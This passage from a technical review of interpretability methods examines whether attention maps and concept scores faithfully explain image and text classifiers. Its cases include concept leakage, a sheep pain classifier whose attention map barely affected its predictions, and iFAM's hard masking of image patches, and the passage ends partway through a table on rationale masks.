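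On MPQA, a collection of annotated news text, accuracy rose from 62.4 to 68.7 per cent when the model only had to distinguish positive, negative and neutral relations. Crowd workers compared the attention maps in about 700 evaluations. They found the supervised maps sensible 93.3 per cent of the time and the unsupervised ones 87.9 per cent. They preferred the supervised map in 34.7 per cent of cases and the unsupervised one in 18.0 per cent, with no preference in the rest.

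To test faithfulness, the researchers masked each word in turn to find the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words someone would have to check, in descending order of attention, to reach that word. With supervised attention, this took 17 words on average. The words ranked above the most influential one held 0.688 of the attention, compared with about 0.5 for a random ranking. The map people preferred was therefore no better than chance at identifying the most influential word.

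The sentiment classifier and the Concept Transformer both have a linear path, so that path doesn't explain the difference between them. The sentiment classifier feeds the weighted average of its vectors into a single linear layer and a softmax. Rigotti and colleagues' proof therefore applies to it as well, so setting one vector's weight to zero must lower the probability of the class that this vector favours most. The proof can hold for a model even when its map misleads readers about its inputs.

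The two results are compatible because the proof is about the attended vectors, whereas Zhong, Shao and McKeown changed the words. Masking one word can change many vectors and their weights, because context mixing spreads information between words. The Concept Transformer's values don't depend on the image, so they can't change in this way, but its weights come from patch vectors that may also combine information from several parts of the image.

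Supervision did help on GFBF, a smaller dataset about whether one thing is good or bad for another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", the key word is "hurt". When the model's prediction was correct, the number of words to check fell from 8.5 to 2.0, and 100 annotated examples were enough for nearly all of this drop. The researchers suspect that annotation length explains the difference between GFBF and MPQA. Annotators marked fewer than two words per example on GFBF but more than four on MPQA, including words that the model may not have needed.

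Accuracy rose on both datasets, so it would not have revealed the problem. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) also found that supervision can make attention more plausible without reducing accuracy, and that deep context mixing makes attention less plausible.

### What a patch's vector describes

The bird version of the Concept Transformer uses a Vision Transformer as its backbone, so its patches exchange information before the concept layer. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how much the patches for one part reveal about other parts in pretrained models. They averaged the patch vectors in each part of a bird or a face and trained a linear classifier to predict attributes from them. They then took the average precision for the part that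 an attribute describes and subtracted the average precision for the other parts. A difference near zero means, for example, that the vectors from a bird's head predict the colour of its wings about as well as the vectors from the wings do.

Some of that overlap is real, because a bird's head and wings often have related colours. The researchers therefore blocked attention between the parts throughout the network and repeated the test, so that each part's vector could contain information only from that part.

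| Backbone | Birds, normal | Birds, parts isolated | Faces, normal | Faces, parts isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Isolating the parts raised the difference for every backbone in the table. The increase was by far the largest on faces, where attributes such as wearing a hat and smiling are mostly unrelated. So in normal use, the vector for one part contains a lot of information about the rest of the object.

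Aniraj and colleagues did not test the Concept Transformer, but its annotation loss does not prevent this problem, because it controls only which patches attend to a concept, not what the vectors of those patches contain. A map could correctly place "red wings" on the wing even if the evidence came from the head.

### Class information in concept scores

Most of the recent research on named concepts is about concept bottleneck models, which predict a score for each concept and then predict the class from those scores. These models don't have to use attention, but here too a score may not match its name. A concept score can carry information about the class that the concept itself doesn't contain. Researchers call this leakage.

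Suppose two species both have red wings, and a model gives the "red wings" concept a weight of 0.30 for one and 0.25 for the other. These weights would look almost identical on a heatmap. But if the concept's β values for the two species differ by 40, the 0.05 difference in weight changes the gap between the species' scores by 2, which may be enough to decide the prediction. The reader would see red wings as the reason in both cases, even though the model had used the concept's weight as a code for the species.

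Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information. For a true concept c, its learned score ĉ and the class y, the leakage is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the class. The value is positive when the score reveals more about the class than the true concept does.

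They also replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones, which should help a model that uses concepts as their names imply. The table's last column shows how much lower accuracy then was than that of a final layer trained on the correct concepts from the start. The models in each pair differ either in λ, the weight on concept learning, or in the type of score, which is a probability ("soft") or an unbounded number ("logit").

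| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Shortfall with correct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

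The model in the last row had perfect concept and class accuracy, yet giving it the correct concepts lowered its class accuracy by 67 points. Concept accuracy only measures whether a score falls on the right side of a threshold, so it misses any information encoded in the exact values. This is a serious problem for the Concept Transformer's evaluation, because a close match to the annotations doesn't rule out leakage either.

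Parisini and colleagues attribute leakage to weak concept supervision, concept scores that can carry more information than a yes or no, incomplete concept lists and unsuitable final layers. Models avoid leakage by design if they learn concepts separately from the task and round each score to 0 or 1, but the Concept Transformer does neither.

A model may also recognise the species first and then report that species' usual attributes. When Rigotti and colleagues recoloured a photograph of a cardinal from red to blue, attention moved from the concept of a red forehead to that of a blue one, and the prediction changed to indigo bunting. This result fits that explanation, but the new colour also suggested a new species, so we can't tell whether the model recognised the attribute or the species first.

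*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models detect an attribute or infer it from the rest of the bird, by changing one attribute and keeping the others. The benchmark has 38,400 generated images based on CUB, filtered by an automatic check and human reviewers. Shown a blue jay with a yellow crown, a concept bottleneck model still predicted a blue crown, along with every other attribute it had learned for blue jays. Neither the concept models nor the vision-language models tested could reliably detect the changed attributes. The same test would suit the Concept Transformer, which was also trained on CUB's bird photographs.

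### Concepts with meaningless names

A classifier can be highly accurate even if its concepts mean nothing. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced learned concepts with random combinations of a backbone's internal values and still got competitive accuracy. In the linear case, if the backbone's vectors vary in only m independent directions, m random combinations are normally enough to reconstruct them, so the final layers can classify as if there were no concepts.

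Concept names can also be misleading when a vision-language model supplies the labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that random labelling mistakes can cancel out, but consistent ones, such as always labelling sky and clouds together, make the model learn a different concept from the one named. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name with random words. When the labelling program looked for each concept only in images of the class it belonged to, the labels revealed the class, so one or two of these meaningless concepts were sometimes enough for a correct prediction.

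Leakage is avoidable. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a loss that penalises class information in the concept scores. Early in training, the scores for "athletic performance" differed sharply between predicted classes. Later, the score distributions for the three classes shown were nearly the same, and concept detection had improved. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports no sign of leakage in its own model, but strong leakage in a model that learns without human concept labels and passes continuous scores to its final layer.

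### Whether leakage is always harmful

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the CUB birds, a model without leakage was 47.6 per cent accurate. A model with 500 additional unnamed values was 73.3 per cent accurate and detected the named concepts almost as well. Training included a loss that rewards correct predictions when the model receives the true concepts.

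The two models also used the named concepts similarly. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five largest weights for each class, about as many as two training runs of the model without leakage did. Without the extra loss, they shared only 2.0.

This is good evidence that unnamed information needn't distort the role of the named concepts. But the unnamed values account for most of the 26-point difference in accuracy, so for many birds a list of named concepts must omit something that decided the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but still considers them useful, which seems reasonable if the user knows they are partial. However, a map of weights that sum to one over the named concepts makes the explanation look complete.

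Leakage can also make a model respond badly to corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even in models that come arbitrarily close to Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage. For example, the unnamed values might compensate for a mistaken concept score, and would still do so after a doctor corrected it.

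The loss Espinosa Zarlenga recommends covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, but a doctor would usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse. Combining the two losses substantially reduced the harm from partial corrections and preserved concept and task accuracy.

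## A sheep pain classifier whose attention map had no effect

In the Concept Transformer, an image can affect the prediction only through the attention weights. By contrast, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, describe a sheep pain classifier whose predictions barely depended on its attention map, even though the map looked clinically sensible. They discovered this by testing their own model, and then built a replacement that makes its predictions through named concepts.

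### The pain scale and the photographs

Sheep are prey animals and usually try to hide signs of illness or injury. Farmers with larger flocks also have less time to look for these signs, according to *Development of an Automated Pain Facial Expression Detection System for Sheep* (McLennan and Mahmoud, 2019). Trained observers can use the Sheep Pain Facial Expression Scale to score pain from a sheep's face. The full scale covers five facial areas and has a maximum total of ten. In the bone-healing study *First steps in the development of an ovine proximal phalanx fracture*, a total of four or more was a reason to change or increase a sheep's pain medication.

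Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán use only the eyes, ears and nose. Their dataset has 484 close-range photographs, with 334 labeled as no pain, 126 as moderate pain and 24 as severe pain. Annotators marked the state of each region. For example, an ear could be flat (level 0), rotated (level 1) or flipped (level 2). A photograph's label is the highest level among its regions, so the model learns to reproduce the annotators' judgment of a face, not an independent measurement of pain.

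The dataset comes from *Sheep Facial Pain Assessment Under Weighted Graph Neural Networks* (Noor, Almeida and colleagues, 2025), whose model was about 92 per cent accurate. That model received a predicted pain level for every region, while the new one receives only each region's location and type. The two results are not comparable because the new model's task is harder.

### Cross-attention with a bypass

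An image network turns each region i into an appearance vector hᵢ. A frozen text encoder turns twelve clinical phrases, four for each type of region, into vectors tₖ. One phrase describes tightening around the eye, for example. The model then computes

eᵢₖ = (W₁hᵢ)·(W₂tₖ) / √d

αᵢₖ = exp(eᵢₖ) / Σⱼ exp(eᵢⱼ)

uᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖW₃tₖ

γᵢ = σ(W₄[hᵢ; uᵢ])

zᵢ = hᵢ + γᵢ ⊙ uᵢ

The first three lines apply ordinary cross-attention from a region to the phrases for its type, producing a text vector uᵢ. The fourth line computes a gate, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale the components of uᵢ. The last line adds the scaled text vector to the appearance vector. A graph layer then combines the vectors of all the regions, and a linear layer turns their average into three class scores.

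Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán had expected this design to explain its own predictions, because "the explanation and computation are the same objects". That is true of uᵢ, but the later layers receive zᵢ, which contains all of the appearance vector hᵢ. The model can therefore classify the sheep from hᵢ without using the phrases.

### Removing one phrase at a time

The trained model seemed to use the phrases. In its map, eyes attended to eye phrases, ears to ear phrases and noses to nose phrases. Its designers had expected the gate to close if the phrases were useless, but it averaged 0.411. The model also came with fluent sentences that named clinical cues.

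Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then removed one phrase at a time from a region's attention, so that the softmax spread the weight over the other three, and measured how much the predicted class's score changed. The score changed by about 0.0001, while the class scores were between about 1 and 10.

The map's orderly pattern came from a fixed mask that prevented each region from attending to phrases for other regions. An untrained model would have shown the same pattern. The mask let the weights vary only within each region's group of four phrases, and there they were all close to 0.25. Each region's text vector was therefore roughly the average of its four phrase vectors, so it was almost the same from one eye to another, and likewise for ears and noses.

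Equal weights explain why the text vector hardly varied between photographs, but not why removing a phrase had so little effect. In the deletion formula from the introduction, a weight of 0.25 gives a first factor of one third, so an effect of 0.0001 means the removed phrase's score differed from the average of the four by only about 0.0003. The formula is approximate here, because more layers follow and each region is one of up to nine, but even nine times that difference would be less than 0.003.

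The four phrases therefore had nearly the same effect on the later layers. This may also be why the weights stayed flat, since moving weight between phrases with the same effect would barely change the training loss.

A month before this study, *3D Weighted Geometric Graph Neural Networks for Sheep Facial Pain Assessment* (Noor, Almeida and Daoudi, 2026) described a related model's attention pattern as matching the clinical scale because it centred on the eyes. The later result is a good reason to treat such a match as evidence of plausibility only.

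### The agreement figure

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also report that a cue agreed with the predicted pain level in only 28 of 86 regions (32.6 per cent). They describe this cue in the abstract and conclusion as the one with the most attention, but in the results section as the one with the largest measured effect, which could easily be a different phrase.

Neither version is strong evidence. If the figure shows attention, the top phrase scored only slightly higher than three others. If it shows measured effects, the effects were so small that their order may mean little.

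They call the result worse than chance, apparently taking chance to be 50 per cent. But their description suggests that only one of the four phrases for each region describes a relaxed face, so a random phrase would agree with a prediction of no pain a quarter of the time and with a prediction of pain three quarters of the time. If 69 per cent of the predictions were "no pain", the same share as in the labels, chance agreement would be about 40 per cent. With only 86 regions, the observed 32.6 per cent is not clearly below that. The effect of 0.0001 is much better evidence that the map was irrelevant.

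### Why an open gate is a misleading sign

A gate's value alone doesn't show how much an input contributes, because the contribution also depends on the vector that the gate multiplies. Attention weights have the same limitation. Even so, people often treat a gate's value as a measure of use. *PQFA* (2026), which combines text and images, states that a larger gate value "indicates a stronger contribution" from the text side. It also tests the model with one kind of input missing, which is more direct evidence.

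Training may not push the gate to zero even if the phrases carry no useful information, contrary to what Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán reasoned. If a nearly constant vector does no harm, closing the gate brings no benefit. The ordinary penalty on large weights does not close it either, because a sigmoid gate with zero weights and bias outputs 0.5. Many of the sheep model's gate values were near 0.5, which is about what a gate that training had hardly changed would produce.

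In *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation*, Shu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied models that outline prostate tumours using three types of MRI scan, with a gate that gives each type a weight. The average weights were similar in the two architectures, nnU-Net (0.52, 0.26 and 0.22) and Mamba (0.47, 0.30 and 0.23). To test the gate, they replaced each patient's weights with the average from the training data. This made almost no difference to nnU-Net, but all 15 Mamba models outlined the tumours less accurately.

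The same replacement would be useful for the sheep classifier. Removing one phrase shows only whether the phrases differ from one another. If all four vectors were identical, they could add a lot to the score and the test would still find no effect. Replacing uᵢ with its average for that type of region would show whether the text vector carries information about the individual sheep, and setting uᵢ to zero would show whether the trained model needs the vector at all.

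### Removing the whole attention module

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán instead trained new models without the module. They measured performance by Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of correct predictions, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each class occurs among the predictions and the labels. A model that always predicted "no pain" would have an accuracy of 0.69 on these photographs but a κ of zero.

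The paper contradicts itself about the result. In two places it puts the cost of removing cross-attention at 0.010, but its full results show κ rising from 0.578 to 0.595. The smaller figure may date from an earlier experiment with shorter training. These are the full results, averaged over five splits of the data:

| Model | κ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and cross-attention | 0.578 | 0.814 |
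| Graph only | 0.595 | 0.822 |
| Cross-attention only | 0.628 | 0.839 |
| Neither | 0.609 | 0.831 |

The experiment showed no reliable effect from adding cross-attention. It lowered κ by 0.017 in the model with a graph and raised it by 0.019 in the model without one, but κ typically varied by 0.05 to 0.08 between splits. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán conclude that every component they added made the model worse, which the table doesn't support for cross-attention.

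### A classifier that receives only concept scores

To remove the bypass, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán built a concept bottleneck model, a type introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their model's eight concepts are the annotated states of the sheep's ears, eyes and nose.

For each region, the model compares the appearance vector with a text vector for each possible state and applies a softmax over the states, so an ear's scores for flat, rotated and flipped sum to one. The model then keeps the highest score for each state across the whole face, so a healthy ear doesn't lower the score of an affected one. A linear layer predicts the pain level from these eight scores alone, as in the linear path of the Concept Transformer. Training rewards both the correct pain level and the correct state of each region.

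The bottleneck reached a κ of 0.524. This is 0.054 below the model with the ineffective map (0.578) and 0.085 below the plain image network (0.609), which provides no explanation. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán present this gap as the measured loss in performance from making the model interpretable, and they consider that loss worth accepting for decisions about an animal's welfare.

The eight states, if correct, would be enough for a perfect score, because the label is the highest level among the annotated regions and a linear layer can work that out from the states. They expected some loss because the whole decision depends on eight numbers, but the loss must therefore come from errors in detecting the states or from how the model combines them.

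### Necessary but not meaningful

In the study's most important experiment, a control, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán kept the same bottleneck but stopped training it on the annotated states. Concept accuracy, the share of regions whose state the model names correctly, fell from 0.801 to 0.109. The κ for pain was 0.528, almost the same as before.

The classifier in the control still receives only eight scores with clinical names. A deletion test would confirm that changing the scores changes the prediction, but the names are wrong. For example, the model could give a high score for "ear rotated" whenever the ear is flat, and the linear layer could learn to treat that score as a sign of no pain. The prediction would then be correct even though the stated reason, a rotated ear, was false.

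The figure of 0.109 fits this kind of mislabelling, because a model that almost never named the most common state would score about this low. Choosing at random among a region's possible states would be right about 40 per cent of the time, so the names were much less accurate than random guesses.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) had already found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), models classified images from 100 classes with over 85 per cent accuracy even when their concepts were random strings or terms from Roman law. The paper traced this to purely linear bottlenecks, which can classify as if there were no concepts. Adding a nonlinear step lowered accuracy by about 25 points when the concepts were irrelevant.

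That remedy is not always enough. The sheep bottleneck already has nonlinear steps and only eight scores, yet it predicted pain equally well when the names were wrong. In Tapli and colleagues' models, training also pushed the scores to match each concept's text, but the sheep control's training did not. A score gets its meaning from training on the concept, and only a comparison with correct labels can show whether that training worked.

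### What the concept scores detect

The supervised model's concept accuracy was 0.801. Always naming the most common state for each type of region would score higher, at 0.869, because most regions are in their normal state. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán therefore also report balanced recall, which is the share of regions recognised correctly in each state, averaged over the states, so that rare states count as much as common ones. On this measure the model scored 0.563, compared with 0.429 for always naming the most common state. They left out one state that occurs only once in the dataset.

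They explain the low overall accuracy as the cost of detecting rare states that indicate pain. Their results for the individual states suggest a different explanation. Combining these with the number of regions in each state gives the accuracy for each part of the face:

| Region | Annotated regions | Accuracy of always naming the common state | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 876 | 0.870 | 0.909 |
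| Eyes | 733 | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Nose | 332 | 0.892 | 0.256 |

The shortfall comes entirely from the nose. The model was more accurate than the simple rule for ears and eyes, and it found 52.5 per cent of rotated ears and 58.7 per cent of partly closed eyes.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán count the shallow V, a mildly tense nose shape, among the states the model learned, because it recognised 37.1 per cent of shallow Vs although they make up only 10.5 per cent of noses. But the model also assigned one of the two tense shapes to about three quarters of relaxed noses, so this is weak evidence that it can tell a shallow V from a relaxed nose.

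The errors affected the explanations. In twelve test photographs, the model assigned the nose shape associated with the most severe pain, an extended V, to six of eleven noses. Annotators had marked all six as relaxed. In each case the model predicted no pain, and the extended V counted in favour of that prediction. A farmer would read that the sheep's strongly tense muzzle was a reason to think the animal was not in pain.

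This is leakage, which Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán attribute to a lack of examples, since the extended V occurs only once in the dataset. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also failed to recognise the relaxed shape, which has 296 examples.

Changing the graph layer gives another clue:

| Version of the bottleneck | κ | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One round of exchange between regions | 0.524 | 0.801 |
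| No exchange | 0.446 | 0.911 |
| Three rounds | 0.412 | 0.913 |

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán argue that the exchange makes each region's score partly reflect the rest of the face, a form of context mixing. This would explain the first two rows, but then three rounds should make the concepts even less accurate, and they did not. Another possibility is that the first version predicts pain better partly because it uses the nose scores as a code. If so, making the concept names accurate reduces pain prediction performance by more than 0.085. The version without exchange scores 0.163 lower than the plain image network.

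*Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a method that trains the concepts first and the classifier afterwards. Using it here would keep the pain labels from altering the concept scores. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán trained both together and did not report a comparison with training them in sequence.

The linear layer's weights offer another sign that the concept names are meaningful. The layer associated flat ears with no pain, rotated ears with moderate pain and flipped ears with severe pain, even though the concept labels did not rank these states by severity. But the pain labels did contain this information, because any photograph with an assessable flipped ear is labelled severe by definition. Learning the order is therefore a modest achievement, and the weights for severe pain differed by only 0.20 between flat and flipped ears.

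### How far the results extend

There were only 24 severe cases, about five per test split, and the models could not reliably recognise severe pain. κ also varied too much between splits to interpret differences of a few hundredths, including the 0.054 drop from adding the bottleneck. The drop in concept accuracy from 0.801 to 0.109 is far larger than that variation, so the finding that a necessary concept can be meaningless doesn't depend on such small differences.

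The paper's example of a successful explanation is also in doubt. According to the text, the model correctly identified moderate pain in a sheep from a rotated ear and a partly closed eye, but according to the caption for the same example, the model predicted no pain.

All the photographs come from one dataset, and the models received the location of each facial region in advance. On a farm, a detector would have to find the regions first, and its mistakes would affect both the prediction and the explanation. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán have also not tested whether the explanations help farmers make better decisions, which they consider the most important gap.

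## Image classifiers that see only the attended regions

The sheep classifier could classify images without using its attention map because its later layers received each region's whole appearance vector. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) describes iFAM, an image classifier that removes unselected parts of the image before its classifying network processes the rest. Ordinary cross-attention can't remove patches completely, because the softmax gives every patch some weight. Two models that use soft cross-attention as an explanation therefore need other arguments that it is faithful.

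### One query for each class

Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, present INTR, which learns a separate query for each class. With 200 bird species, 200 queries attend to the same image patches, and each produces its own map and its own weighted average. The model compares every average with a single learned vector w. In a simplified version with one attention layer, the score of class i is

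Lᵢ = Σₚ αᵢₚsₚ, where sₚ = w·vₚ

Here αᵢₚ is the weight that class i gives to patch p. In the text classifiers, all classes shared one map and a vector's score depended on the class. In INTR, each class has its own map and a patch's score is the same for every class, so only the attention weights can make one class score higher than another. Paul and colleagues argue that training therefore forces each class to attend to distinctive patterns, and that changing the weights would noticeably change the prediction.

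The correct class needs different weights from the others to win, but its largest weight can be on a patch that adds nothing to its score. Suppose three patches have scores of 2, 0 and 0. A class with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 0.6 and beats a class with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which scores 0.2. The winning class's largest weight is on the second patch, which has a score of 0. Training favours weight on high-scoring patches, so such maps may be uncommon, but the equations allow them.

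The full model also has six decoder layers with residual connections that bypass the attention. Two classes could therefore receive different scores even if their attention maps were identical in the last layer, which is the one Paul and colleagues display.

Their evaluation is mainly qualitative. When they removed the red spots from a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, INTR no longer classified it correctly. When they recoloured a Baltimore oriole's belly to resemble an orchard oriole's, INTR predicted an orchard oriole. The maps changed where the photographs were edited. INTR evidently depends on these markings, but so would most accurate classifiers, since the markings distinguish the species. The edits don't test whether the dark regions of a map are irrelevant to the prediction.

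INTR was less accurate than a standard ResNet-50 on six of eight datasets. The largest gap was on the CUB bird dataset, where INTR scored 71.8 per cent and ResNet-50 scored 83.8. Paul and colleagues suspect that complex backgrounds and small objects caused it. *Prompt-CAM* applies a similar idea to pretrained Vision Transformers, using learned prompts for each class.

### A detector's cross-attention as its explanation

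INTR's decoder comes from DETR, the object detector on which Chefer and colleagues tested their rules. In DETR and its successors, each query stands for a possible object. *EIVE* treats a query's cross-attention as a map of the evidence for its object. It picks the query whose predicted class and box best match the object, then merges that query's maps from all six decoder layers, favouring regions that stand out in every layer.

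The paper tests these maps by adding or deleting image regions in order of importance and tracking the detector's confidence. A good map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The table gives the results on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, next to the best result from any of five other explanation methods.

| Detector | Insertion, *EIVE* | Insertion, best other method | Deletion, *EIVE* | Deletion, best other method |
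|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.229 | 0.238 | 0.730 | 0.768 |
| Conditional DETR | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.297 | 0.290 |
| DAB-DETR | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.387 | 0.310 | 0.321 | 0.314 |
| DINO | 0.318 | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.317 |

*EIVE* scored best on insertion for three detectors but on deletion for only one, although most of the deletion differences were small. It took less than 0.08 seconds per object, while the two methods that repeatedly alter the image took between 18 and 118 seconds. Merging the layers' maps added little. With DETR, the last layer's map alone scored 0.224 for insertion and 0.740 for deletion.

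Another method also scored better than *EIVE* on deletion for a set of low-light photographs. The paper suggests that methods based on altering the image highlight more of an object's surroundings, so deletion removes more evidence. If so, the detectors were using context that *EIVE*'s compact maps don't highlight. With Deformable DETR, the brightest point of the map fell on the object 99.6 per cent of the time, but this shows only that the map is plausible.

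### A yes-or-no mask

In iFAM, a selector processes the whole image and a predictor classifies only the patches that the selector keeps. Both are Vision Transformers. The model works as follows:

1. The selector gives each patch a set of weights over K object parts and the background. It learns the parts from class labels alone, with extra losses that favour coherent regions.
2. Each patch goes entirely to one part or to the background. The parts then merge into a single mask, in which patch i has the value 1 if it belongs to any part and 0 if it is background.
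3. The predictor starts again from the original image. In every layer, it adds a number Mᵢⱼ to the raw attention score between patches i and j. This number is 0 if the mask keeps both patches and −∞ otherwise.
4. The predictor classifies the image from the resulting vectors.

Since exp(−∞) is zero, the softmax gives every unselected patch zero weight. It also matters that the mask applies from the start, before context mixing can carry background information into the selected patches. Aniraj and colleagues call this early masking, whereas late masking applies the mask only to the final vectors.

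Training a yes-or-no choice is difficult because a small change in a patch's weights usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero. iFAM uses a workaround called the straight-through estimator:

s = s_soft + stop(s_hard − s_soft)

Here s_soft is the mask before rounding, s_hard is the mask after rounding, and "stop" tells the training program to treat the bracketed term as a constant. So s equals s_hard but has the gradient of s_soft. A patch with a soft value of 0.45 might count as 0 when the model makes its prediction, but training can still raise that value until the selector keeps the patch.

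The resulting guarantee is easy to state. If S is the mask, x_S the selected patches and f the predictor, then

prediction = f(x_S, S), where S depends on the whole image x

Changing pixels outside the mask can't change the prediction as long as the mask stays the same. But those pixels can change the mask, and the predictor receives each patch's position along with the patch, so the shape of the mask is part of its input.

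The mask also doesn't rank the patches it keeps. The predictor mixes information among them like any other Transformer, so a mask covering a bird doesn't show whether the beak or the wing determined the predicted species. An INTR map is more detailed, but it doesn't guarantee that any part of the image was excluded from the prediction.

### Tests on unusual backgrounds

If a classifier doesn't use the background, changing the background shouldn't affect its accuracy. Aniraj and colleagues trained models on the CUB photographs and tested them on ordinary photographs and on Waterbird200, which places the same species on misleading backgrounds. All the models below use a DINOv2 backbone. PDiscoFormer, the part-finding method that iFAM uses as its selector, here classifies images by itself with late masking.

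| Model | Accuracy, ordinary backgrounds (%) | Accuracy, misleading backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 91.6 | 68.4 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 89.2 | 76.6 |
| PDiscoFormer, four parts | 89.1 | 76.0 |
| iFAM, four parts | 90.1 | 86.1 |
| iFAM with soft masks | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| Late mask from a trained segmenter | 90.7 | 74.8 |
| Early mask from a trained segmenter | 91.4 | 88.8 |

iFAM scores 1.5 percentage points lower than the fine-tuned network on ordinary backgrounds and 17.7 points higher on misleading ones. The last two rows are the clearest evidence for early masking. Even with a segmenter trained to outline birds, late masking does no better on misleading backgrounds than a frozen network with no mask.

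Most of the robustness comes from masking early. Making the mask binary is necessary for the guarantee but adds much less robustness. Soft masks applied early give nearly the same accuracy, probably because training already pushes their values towards 0 and 1. The difference is somewhat larger on MetaShift, a test of telling cats from dogs, where accuracy on the harder group of images is 88.6 per cent with binary masks and 86.3 per cent with soft ones.

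In the later study of birds and faces, Aniraj and colleagues found a bigger difference. They extended the design so that the predictor processes each part separately, and tested it on chest X-rays. They measured how often the part that best predicted a finding overlapped the area that radiologists had marked. The rate was 0.58 for a single-stage model, 0.28 with soft early masks, 0.56 with binary masks that passed no gradient to the selector, and 0.76 with the straight-through estimator. Isolating the parts was therefore not enough by itself to raise the rate. Any overlap counted as a success, and the straight-through masks were the largest, so their size may account for some of the improvement.

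iFAM also did well on other datasets. In a chest X-ray task, the model had to detect a collapsed lung, and drainage tubes in the images could give the diagnosis away. On the hardest group of images, iFAM had an AUC of 65.9 per cent, while PDiscoFormer's was 48.1, about the level of guessing. Their overall AUCs were similar, at 92.1 and 92.6.

On ImageNet-9, replacing a background typical of the object's class with a random one lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for iFAM and 6.0 for an ordinary DINOv2 network. iFAM's predictor receives only the selected patches, so its 2.4-point drop must come from the selector, which either kept some of the background or changed the mask in response to it.

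A faithful mask can still select the wrong regions. In MetaShift's training images, cats are mostly indoors and dogs outdoors, while all the test images are indoors. When Aniraj and colleagues raised the number of parts from four to eight, accuracy on the harder group fell from 88.6 to 78.8 per cent because one part covered indoor objects. The masks showed this error, and removing that part raised accuracy to 81.7 per cent.

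Removing a part is the closest the study comes to a deletion test. In the chest X-ray task, removing one part raised iFAM's AUC on the hardest group from 65.9 to 67.3 but lowered its overall AUC to 90.6. PDiscoFormer's AUC on the hardest group stayed at 48.1. With late masking, the other parts' vectors may still contain information from the removed part.

Running two networks also takes more computation. Aniraj and colleagues estimate an increase of about 30 per cent if the predictor receives 30 per cent of the patches, but they report in a later study that its two-stage design roughly doubles the computation.

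### When the selection gives away the answer

The main objection to this design comes from research on text. In 2016, Lei and colleagues introduced a classifier in which a selector extracts words and a predictor, trained together with the selector, receives only those words. DeYoung and colleagues call such models faithful by construction, and their reason applies equally to iFAM.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object that the selector has processed the whole text and may already have computed the answer. It could then encode that answer in the position or number of the words it extracts. The L2X digit classifier described earlier did this with a single pixel.

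To test whether this was possible in practice, they trained a separate network to predict each model's decision from the mask, without any words. The models included FRESH, a 2020 method by Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace that trains the selector first and then the predictor.

| Dataset | Guessing (%) | Mask from Lei and colleagues' model (%) | Mask from FRESH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
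| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
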